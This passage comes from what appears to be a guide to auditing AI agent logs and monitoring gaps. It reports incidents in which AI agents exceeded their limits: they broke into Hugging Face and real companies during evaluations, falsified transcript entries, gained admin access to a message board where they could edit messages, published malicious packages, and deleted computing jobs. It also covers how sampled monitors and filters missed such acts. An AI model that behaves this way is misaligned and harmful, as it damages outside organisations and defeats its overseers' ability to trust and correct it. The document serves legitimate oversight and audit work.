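They then ran two automatic checks. The first searched the harness's log for each item in the ledger, such as a model reply or a tool output, and flagged anything missing as an omission. The second searched the ledger for each item in the log and flagged anything without a match as fabricated or altered. Short lists of exemptions covered text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as a notice that a run has ended. The mechanism took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format.

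These checks caught all 28 false aider logs. A harder test used 84 runs of three harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team fixed every rule before any records existed, then made altered copies of 66 records, each with one item removed, changed or added. The checks reported 64 of the 66 alterations. The check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, and the check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, all SWE-agent logs that had lost something.

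A check that never flagged anything would also score perfectly on clean records. To rule this out, the team compared 199 clean records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the check flagged every one.

The checks also reported 109 of 115 alterations, including 43 of 44 omissions, in records from runs with a DeepSeek model. The team hadn't used that model when writing the rules for most of the formats. The false alarms in this test are harder to interpret because the team added some exemptions after seeing the records. The checks flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals with only the exemptions named in advance, and one with the later exemptions included. Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause, a final tool output that the harness never sent back to the model. The GPT-5.5 test gives a cleaner estimate because nobody could adjust the rules to fit its records. All the tasks in the study took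 seven minutes or less, so it is still unknown how the method performs on agents that run for days.

### What the comparison found in ordinary logs

The second writer also revealed the omissions in SWE-agent, which the team had run as released. Of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 sent to SWE-agent, 37 are missing from the saved logs. Twenty-one are missing because SWE-agent does not accept several calls at once. Another 14 included a setting that it rejects, and the last two are unexplained.

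The losses depended heavily on which model the harness ran on. Dai and colleagues classed 4 of 28 records as misleading when SWE-agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 when it ran on DeepSeek V4 and 15 of 28 when it ran on GPT-5.5. An operator who tests a log for completeness should therefore repeat the test after changing the model, even if the logging code stays the same.

The team found 33 misleading records among 365, 31 from SWE-agent and two from aider. The true number may be slightly higher, because the automatic check caught only 15 of the 19 GPT-5.5 runs with a missing call. Most of the other differences between log and ledger were bookkeeping. The overall figure of 9% is not a rate for agent logs in general, because the other three harnesses in the study produced no misleading records.

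An auditor is unlikely to find a second writer built into an agent framework, since none of the sixteen that Dai and colleagues examined had one. Three kept an append-only audit log, which is better than one the software can overwrite, but the other thirteen did not. Fourteen of the sixteen either kept no durable record of a session or rewrote or deleted it in normal use.

These findings come from language models that had to cite a file and line for each verdict. Human annotators re-checked some other properties in the audit, but not this one. The audit could not include products without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and it doesn't cover what operators add themselves. For example, a firm that routes its agent's email through an independent gateway has a second source of email records, whatever the framework keeps.

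### What a second writer misses

A second system's log covers only what passes through that system. If an agent can reach a webmail site, it can send email that the firm's gateway never handles, and the two logs will match even though neither includes that email. Zhao lists this as something that reconciling logs can't settle about the claim "every external action is logged".

The operator can reduce the risk by closing the other routes and testing that they are closed. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging relay, and no outside connection succeeded. When they repeated the aider runs under similar confinement, the harness couldn't download a file it normally used, which was good evidence that the route was closed. Without the file, the harness fell back to a lower limit on reply length, and seven runs ended after a single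 call to the model, so the team had to fix the limit and start again.

The second writer's location also matters. In another experiment, the team intercepted the output of failing tests and replaced it with a passing result before either the model or the log received it. The relay recorded the false result because that was what the harness sent. The monitor on the computer had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. Comparing the two records revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. Similarly, a gateway's copy of an email that says "approved by the finance director" proves that someone sent those words, but confirming the approval requires a separate record.

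A check can also miss false entries if its matching rules are too loose. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the checking rules and asked it to slip one false item past them in each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same run, and all passed, because the rules required only that the sentence appear somewhere in the ledger. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger entry match only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original rule had flagged none. An auditor of emails must also choose between a loose rule and a strict one. If the agent's log lists two identical emails and the gateway delivered one, a rule that lets both entries match the single delivery will miss the false one.

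An operator who runs both the agent and the ledger could rewrite both records. To guard against this, the team retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. When they later added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies for only 192 of 268 calls from one and 234 of 316 from the other. The auditor also has to ask whether the provider's record is complete, because a missing copy doesn't prove that the call never happened.

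### Reading a log for gaps

Organisations without a second record may ask a person or a language model to read the log and report anything that seems missing. Dai and colleagues tested this with 115 records from the runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and a carefully altered copy of each. Even when shown both versions side by side, a strong model picked out the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Each reader then judged one version at a time.

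| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Copies with an item removed that the reader flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| Human volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini had a high detection rate, but it also flagged many clean records. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with something removed and 20% of the clean ones, so a flag from it was almost no evidence of an omission.

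Suppose 90 of an auditor's 1,000 records are faulty, about the share that Dai and colleagues found in ordinary logs. At the rates in the table, Claude would flag about 44 of the faulty records and 47 sound ones. Gemini would flag about 77 faulty and 380 sound ones. Either list might help the auditor decide where to look first, but an unflagged record could easily be incomplete.

The readers did no better with the aider logs in which a reply was left out while the program was running. Asked directly whether each log was a faithful account, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs with an omission and 5 of 13 without one. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with an omission and 11 of 14 without one.

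Yet in 74% to 91% of runs, the same models used the harness's record to correctly name the fault in the software the agents were fixing. A clear and correct explanation of a run is therefore poor evidence that its log is complete. The models also overestimated the share of their evidence that came from anything beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Earlier research found that language models have trouble with missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked for the missing ones. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested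 this way scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

The models were worse at finding missing lines when fewer were missing, which is discouraging for auditors because a log may lack only one entry in thousands. Performance rose by an average of 35.7% when the researchers put a visible marker wherever they had removed something. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which relates each part of a text to the others, has nothing to relate where text is absent. The models tested are now old, so their scores aren't a reliable measure of current systems. A simple file-comparison program can also do the task, but it needs both versions, so it can't help an auditor who has only one log.

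Two papers from 2026 show that the difficulty persists. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check medical notes against consultation transcripts. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one known error. When the error was something added or altered, eight versions of the checker ranked the flawed note below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes didn't produce a usable detector.

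*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examines models that review lists of acceptable answers. Small models found wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A more advanced model seemed to narrow the gap to about 1.5 times, but it also proposed additions to lists that were already complete. After accounting for these false alarms, the researchers found no sign that it could tell when an entry was missing. It was more willing to add entries, which increased both its correct additions and its false alarms.

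Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. Their system first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one, which gave the model something definite to look for. One version caught 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes, while another caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most of the incomplete notes.

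Checking a document against a list of expected items works only if the list comes from outside that document. For notes on a consultation, the list could come from the transcript. For a log of an agent's emails, it could be the gateway's record of deliveries. If the entries in the log and the gateway's record share an identifier, a short program can look up each delivery in the log without asking a model to judge what is missing.

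## How outcomes become unverifiable

The insurer in the opening example lost an hour of its approval log in a storage migration. A system can also fail to write a record at all, or lose it while writing. A surviving record may still lack a field, contain false entries or belong to a company that restricts access to it. Knowing the cause helps an auditor choose which other sources to try and judge whether the gap affects one item or thousands.

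### Events that the system never recorded

Organisations use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own AI agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative changes that the company logs, such as publishing an agent, and states that this logging is on by default for every customer. In August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog confirmed that some of these changes left no log entry.

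Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes the test. The researchers created a new agent, made several of the changes on Microsoft's list and searched the log. After 30 minutes it showed only two kinds of Copilot Studio activity. They waited 24 hours in case the other entries were delayed, but none appeared. Four kinds of change left no record: publishing an agent, sharing it, changing how its users sign in, and changing the settings of a separate log that can store the agent's conversations.

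The fourth gap could mislead an auditor about the conversation log. If that log is empty for a week, the administrative log should show whether someone had turned conversation logging off. If the entry recording that change is missing, the auditor can't tell whether there were no conversations or they weren't logged.

Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and had fixed all four kinds of entry by early October 2025. When Datadog repeated the test in November, two of the four, for changes to sign-in settings and to conversation logging, were missing again. These entries were still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the fault. The original gap is well established, but the evidence for the later one comes from Datadog's own tests.

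An auditor can copy Datadog's method by making a harmless change to a test agent and checking whether the log records it. The result applies only to the time of the test. Datadog knows that the gap existed on 29 August 2025 but not when it began, so an auditor who found no sign-in changes in the log for July 2025 would have to call the outcome unverifiable.

For the affected period, Datadog suggests searching other logs, including those that record sign-ins to Copilot Studio and when agents were created or deleted. Auditors can use these to identify who was using the product, but not which settings they changed. However, if nobody with editing rights signed in that week, and changing the settings required signing in, a complete sign-in log would show that nobody changed them.

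The other Microsoft case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an organisation's files to answer questions. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that Copilot had opened it. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he writes that he found the problem by chance while testing a product that depended on the log, so ordinary users could have caused the same gap without noticing. Microsoft rated the problem "important" too, scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already described the fault at a security conference in August 2024.

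Korman calls the resulting log "empty", but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. A search for the file's name would find nothing in either case, but a search by user and time could find the incomplete event, which would at least show that the person was using Copilot. The auditor could then look for the text of Copilot's reply, which Microsoft also stores in compliance records in the user's mailbox. The article also reports a test after the fix, in which the audit record included the file names.

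An auditor who didn't know about this fault would probably have treated the log as complete and reported that Copilot had not opened a file. After learning of it, the auditor would have to change every such finding from the affected period to "unverifiable". A vendor's documentation is therefore weak evidence that a log is complete, especially if the vendor doesn't tell customers when logging fails.

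### Records lost during writing

A program can create a record correctly and still lose it before storing it. Jing (2026) measured this in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, using a system that checks an agent's commands before they run. The system adds an entry to a shared file, the ledger, for each decision, each execution and the steps that close a case. The ledger contained all the expected entries when Jing ran the test cases one at a time, but it lost many of them when several programs wrote to it at once.

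| Programs writing at once | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

Such losses typically happen when two programs find the end of the file at the same moment and both start writing there, so one entry overwrites the other. Jing also found 12 damaged, or "torn", lines. The fix was a lock that lets only one program write at a time, and an instruction to put each entry on the disk before continuing. No records went missing in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

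These percentages come from one author's software on one Windows computer, so they don't predict the losses in other ledgers. Many databases already prevent this kind of collision. But a completeness test that sends one event at a time can give a perfect result for a log that loses a tenth of its entries when two agents write to it at once. The auditor should test the log with as many simultaneous writers as it has in normal use.

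Even a moderate loss rate makes a missing approval hard to interpret. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails and a person approves 990 of them. If the ledger loses 9.66% of the approvals, about 96 approved emails will have no record, along with the 10 that nobody approved. An auditor who reported all 106 as breaches would be wrong about 96. At the loss rate for eight writers, about 320 emails would have no approval on record, including the same 10 breaches.

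Records can also disappear when a program reads the ledger. Jing found that the program skipped malformed lines without warning, so nobody would know that entries were missing unless a separate check counted them. An auditor can compare the number of lines in the file with the number of entries the program loaded. If the file has 10,000 lines and the program loaded 9,988, the missing approval could be in one of the other 12. Someone who opens the file directly may still be able to read the recipient or the time in a damaged line.

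When one entry completely overwrites another, an auditor can't detect the loss by counting lines, because the overwritten entry leaves no line. The auditor needs either sequence numbers that each program assigns before writing or a second record of the same events.

### Records without the needed field

Copilot's incomplete audit events are an example of a wider problem. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. They use two measures to distinguish incomplete entries from missing ones. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and *record fidelity* is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. The database log would score well on coverage but badly on fidelity.

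Stated formally, their result about missing fields concerns rules that a program can check, such as "a person must approve this tool's use". For each rule π, let F be the set of fields needed to decide it. Let S be the set of steps whose recorded fields could help, which for an approval rule includes the approvals as well as the actions. If S is not empty, and at least one field in F is missing from every step in S, then

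π(L) = ⊥

where L is the log and ⊥ means that the log can't decide the rule. The other two possible results are "comply" and "violate".

If a log doesn't record who approved an email, it is the same whether an authorised person approved the email or the agent approved it itself, as in Zhao's lemma about identical records.

One missing field can make it impossible to tell whether several rules were followed. For example, a charity's email log might record when each email was sent, who received it and who requested it, but not who approved it.

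| Rule | Fields needed | Can the log decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends nothing between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. | Time | Yes |
| The agent sends nothing to addresses on a blocked list | Recipient | Yes |
| A person approves every email | Approver | No |
| The finance director approves every email to a bank | Recipient, approver | No |
| Nobody approves an email that they requested | Requester, approver | No |

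Nian and colleagues define the *structural policy decidability rate* as the share of rules that can be decided from the record. Here, two of the five rules can be decided, so the rate is 40%. Adding the approver to each entry would raise it to 100%. An engineer can calculate the rate before the system runs, which makes it an easy way to find the fields that matter most.

The rate gives every rule the same weight, so an operator could raise it by adding trivial rules about the time of day. It also doesn't measure whether entries are missing, so a log that omits half the emails could still score 100%.

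The proposition also treats every required field as necessary in every case, which is stricter than some rules need. For the rule about emails to banks, the log has no approver but lists the recipients, so the auditor can mark an email to a school as "not applicable". Only the emails to banks are unverifiable. Checking each item separately can therefore leave far fewer unknowns than declaring the whole rule undecidable.

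If a system never captured a field, nobody can add it to old entries, but another source may contain part of the information. Nian and colleagues describe a method that recovers authorship from the text. As each agent writes, the software slightly alters its word choice in a pattern that someone with the right key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents working together, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. On another measure, after the researchers removed all the agents' names, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5%, against at most 4.2% for the alternatives. The operator has to install the method in advance, and it can't check policies. It might show which agent wrote an email, but not whether a person approved it.

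### Records deleted after their retention period

Operators also delete records on purpose, because storage costs money and privacy law limits how long they may keep personal data. The EU AI Act sets minimum retention periods for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and policing.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to allow automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the product after sale, and monitoring its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the results, and the input data for searches that led to a match.

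The list doesn't require keeping the input data for searches without a match. If someone asks whether the software failed to recognise a person whose face was in the database, a log that meets only the minimum may not contain the image needed to check.

Two other articles cover how long logs must be kept. Under Article 19, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, may set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26(6) gives deployers (the organisations that use the systems) a similar duty with the same six-month minimum.

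None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, an auditor who finds that an operator has deleted its logs needs another basis for calling the deletion a breach, such as a contract, a different law or the operator's own policy.

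Once the rules apply, six months will still be short for many audits. Suppose an employer's screening system rejects a job applicant on 10 January 2028, and the employer keeps its logs for exactly six months. If the applicant complains in September, the entry will have been gone since July. An auditor who starts work in January 2029 on the whole of 2028 will have no logs for the first half of the year.

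The auditor could argue that keeping logs for only six months doesn't suit the purpose of a system that is audited annually. It is safer to collect the logs every few months, or to ask the operator at the start of the year to suspend deletion. If the logs are already gone, the auditor should check that the retention schedule explains their absence. A deletion job that ran on the expected date and removed everything older than six months is good evidence that it does. If only one week of logs is missing, the schedule doesn't explain the gap.

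### Records that outsiders can't fully see or trust

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and what they couldn't check.

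The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way reveals little about agents without those signs. Before the third visit, the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a broader set, chosen by searching for use of the message board where the agents had communicated. In total, the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

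OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so the report is weak evidence about the first eleven days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which describes the data better. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards from May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the agreement excluded both.

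The investigators could request data but couldn't retrieve it themselves from OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed some details of how the model was trained and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, but it is much more useful than an unexplained gap.

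They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some decisions during drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset. To estimate how much, the investigators randomly chose 100 messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on a 90% figure is about six percentage points.

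The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Such estimates are precise enough to graph activity by the hour, but not to establish that an approval came four seconds before an email.

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. Their automated search missed some known cases, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. They can't rule out more skilful falsification, but consider it unlikely because they would expect to have also seen attempts of intermediate quality. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same search being able to detect those attempts.

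A false entry can be worse for an auditor than a missing one, because a missing approval at least prompts a question, while a falsified one looks in order. The 7% figure doesn't mean that 7% of the entries were false, or that the other transcripts were sound. Where a finding depends on one entry, the auditor should look for confirmation in a source that the agent couldn't alter. That was difficult here even for the message board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, the agents had obtained administrator access that probably let them edit or delete messages. The investigators saw no successful attempt but couldn't rule one out.

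The amount of material also limited the investigation. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of it, which cost about $400,000 in model use, and the agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors but expect others remain. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

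### What to write down for an unverifiable item

An auditor who marks an item "unverifiable" should record enough for another person to understand the gap and perhaps close it. The following invented entry concerns whether Copilot opened a salary file for a contractor on 14 July 2025.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The source sought | The Microsoft 365 audit log of the contractor's use of Copilot on 14 July 2025 |
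| The attempt | On 2 October 2026 the auditor searched by user and date; the search returned three events, none with a file name |
| The reason it failed | Before the fix in August 2025, an event could omit the name of a file that Copilot had read |
| Alternative sources tried | Compliance records in the contractor's mailbox, which the firm deleted when the contract ended |
| The record that would have settled the matter | An event listing every file that Copilot opened for the contractor that day |

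The details of an attempt to verify an outcome let someone else repeat the search and notice a mistake, such as the wrong time zone. They also prove that there was an attempt, and without that proof a reader can't distinguish an unverifiable outcome from one that nobody checked.

The auditor should state the reason for the failure specifically enough to show whether trying again could help. "Log unavailable" could mean that a server was down for ten minutes, that a vendor refused access or that the data no longer exist. The auditor can retry the server the next day or ask the vendor's legal department to reconsider, but has to look elsewhere if the data are gone. If the source is incomplete or contains false entries, the auditor should also state which period or fields are affected, because other findings may depend on the same source.

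Listing the alternatives keeps the next auditor from repeating the same work and may reveal a source that nobody has tried. In the example, someone might know of a backup of the mailbox. The description of the missing record shows engineers what the system should log in future. It should name the writer and the fields, since engineers wouldn't know what to change if it only asked for "better logging".

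The report needs a separate entry for the loss of a log because the auditor may be able to prove that the insurer broke its record-keeping rules without knowing whether anyone approved the email. Approval depends on what happened before the email was sent, so the auditor judges the record-keeping separately, by looking at the insurer's retention duties and what happened during the migration. Whether the insurer should also lose the benefit of the doubt about the email is a separate dispute.

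The two findings can also change independently. If the approver's mailbox contains a valid approval, the email is in order, but the insurer still lost an hour of its log and could lose another. Conversely, if an operator deletes a log on schedule after the required period, an old email may be unverifiable even though the operator did nothing wrong.

One lost hour of server records may affect forty emails. If the auditor notes the loss only beside each email, a manager may count forty faults and assign forty people to investigate them. If the auditor instead makes a single entry for the lost hour and lists the affected emails, the manager can send the repair to the team that runs the server. If a backup turns up later, the auditor can use the list to find the emails to recheck.

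## How outcomes go unchecked, and what a clean search supports

An auditor who tries to open a lost log usually gets an error message. If nobody tries to open a log, no error appears, so never-checked items are easy to overlook.

Suppose a charity's agent sent 10,000 external emails last year, and an auditor reports that a search found none sent without approval. With the invented figures below, that finding would be based on 100 emails.

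| Step | Emails remaining |
|---|---|
| The agent sent external emails | 10,000 |
| The auditor limited the scope to head office and left out two branches | 8,000 |
| The monitoring tool had no connection to the agent's newest account | 7,000 |
| A filter kept only emails with attachments | 1,400 |
| The search tool stopped after 1,000 results | 1,000 |
| The auditor read a random sample | 100 |

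The sample fairly represents the 1,000 emails it was drawn from, but the result would be the same even if every email from the branches or the newest account lacked an approval.

### Scopes, samples, filters and unfinished searches

A narrow audit does little harm if the report states its scope, but a gap that nobody notices is worse. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such a gap. Anthropic had been extending its monitoring of the AI agents used inside the company but had missed evaluations, the tests it runs on its models. The largest omission was tests in other companies' environments. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

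Sampling works well for common faults. If 10% of emails lack an approval, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include some of them. Sampling is less reliable for rare faults. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, lists how much internal traffic Anthropic's monitors covered. One monitor covered every exchange in certain kinds of agent work. Another covered 25% of the most consequential actions by coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which a model used tools, and 0.02% of the remainder. The blogger adds that the security incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all occurred in the 0.2% category.

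If seven runs out of many thousands contain an attack, a monitor that samples 0.2% of runs has a 1.4% chance of sampling any of them. A monitor that samples single actions at that rate would pick about four from a run of 2,000 actions, which may be too few to recognise what the agent was doing.

A filter discards items before anyone reads them, usually because there are too many to read. A discarded item can count as checked if a breach would require the feature the filter tests for. For a rule about external emails, an auditor can safely discard emails with only internal recipients, provided that the log lists every recipient. But if the rule also covers emails without attachments, any that the filter discards were never checked, even though a program processed them.

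Searches can also end too soon. Many search tools return results in pages or stop at a fixed maximum, so an auditor should suspect a cut-off when a search returns exactly 1,000 results. Comparing the number of results retrieved with the tool's count of all matches usually reveals the cut-off. An early stop is harder to notice when an AI agent does the searching, because the agent decides when to stop.

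A reader can also stop partway through a single item. In one evaluation that Anthropic describes, a model took 1,881 actions and published malicious software at around the 1,400th. Someone who read only the first 1,000 would have seen the preparations but not the attack.

### Anthropic's search for intrusions

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found that, across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

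All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it mistook for the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. One of those systems leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to get further into that company's systems. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

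Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an AI agent to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. In them, staff found a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

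The fourth intrusion dated from January and, as CNA reported on 9 September, went undetected until August despite the company-wide review. Anthropic's July statement that the earliest incidents dated from April was therefore wrong, although it was a fair summary of what the search had found.

The January run wasn't among the 141,006 runs, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. To catch such an omission, an auditor has to compare the list of runs searched with a list that someone compiled separately from the search, perhaps from billing records. This applies the second-writer method to the auditor's own work.

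Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had pressed Anthropic on the same point. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluation environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Network logs could show an outside connection even if a search missed the transcript, and Anthropic had already acknowledged that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

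Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained open internet access in the 141,006 runs. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote mistakenly that the AI had that access in all of them. The blogger's main objection still holds: Anthropic's monitoring had not revealed the intrusions before events at another company prompted a search, so the lack of other findings from that monitoring is weak evidence that nothing else went wrong.

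### The wider scan and its wording

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

| Stage | What Anthropic examined | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July review | 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | Agentic search | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | The set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A further scan | A fourth incident, in one run |
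| Wider scan, first stage | About 481 million transcripts, including red-team work, many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and logs of subagents (agents started by other agents) | A filter for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses | 9.2 million flagged |
| Wider scan, second stage | The 9.2 million flagged transcripts | Review by Claude | The four known incidents, and no others "of similar or worse severity" |

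About 472 million transcripts, or 98% of the collection, never reached the second stage. The filter reasonably looked for internet access, since a model can't break into a company over the internet without it, but a transcript does not always show that access. For example, a model might run a program that contains a web address and prints only "done". The scan also covered "many" non-cyber evaluations, which suggests that it left some out.

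Anthropic's phrase "of similar or worse severity" leaves open how many less severe cases the scan found, if any. In such a case, a model might have reached a real company's login page and failed to guess the password, or read a file that the company had left exposed.

It is also unclear how severe an incident had to be to count as "similar", because the four incidents differ. Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. The research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real. If only incidents as severe as the first counted, the scan might have set aside another like the second. Readers could interpret the result better if they knew the severity criterion and how many cases fell below it.

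Anthropic worded another clean result more precisely. After the July incidents, it ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations of pre-release models. In the evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox software, which is meant to isolate tests from other systems, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. Readers can see from this wording which runs the claim covers and that less serious problems existed. The claim would not have covered the July incidents, which happened in a partner's environment.

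### Traffic that never reached the monitor

A monitor can work perfectly and still miss traffic that is never sent to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on such a gap. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block exchanges that might help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

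A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking, along with the logging of flagged exchanges. An auditor who counted flags on those platforms would have found none for eleven months, no matter what the contractors typed. Sending a harmless message designed to trigger the classifier would have exposed the fault at once. An auditor can repeat that test for every route by which people or programs reach a model, since a test on the public website doesn't show whether a contractor platform has the same fault.

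Readers of Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, were unlikely to notice the missing check, because Anthropic had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems exist.

The exchanges were not checked at the time, but transcripts survived, so Anthropic could check them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every human turn from the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered topics with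 both harmless and harmful uses.

The later search examined what people typed, so it could have missed dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. According to ai.rud.is, it covered retained transcripts, so any that Anthropic had already deleted would be unverifiable. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

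In another incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started subagents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot verify this because there is no record.

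### The rule of three

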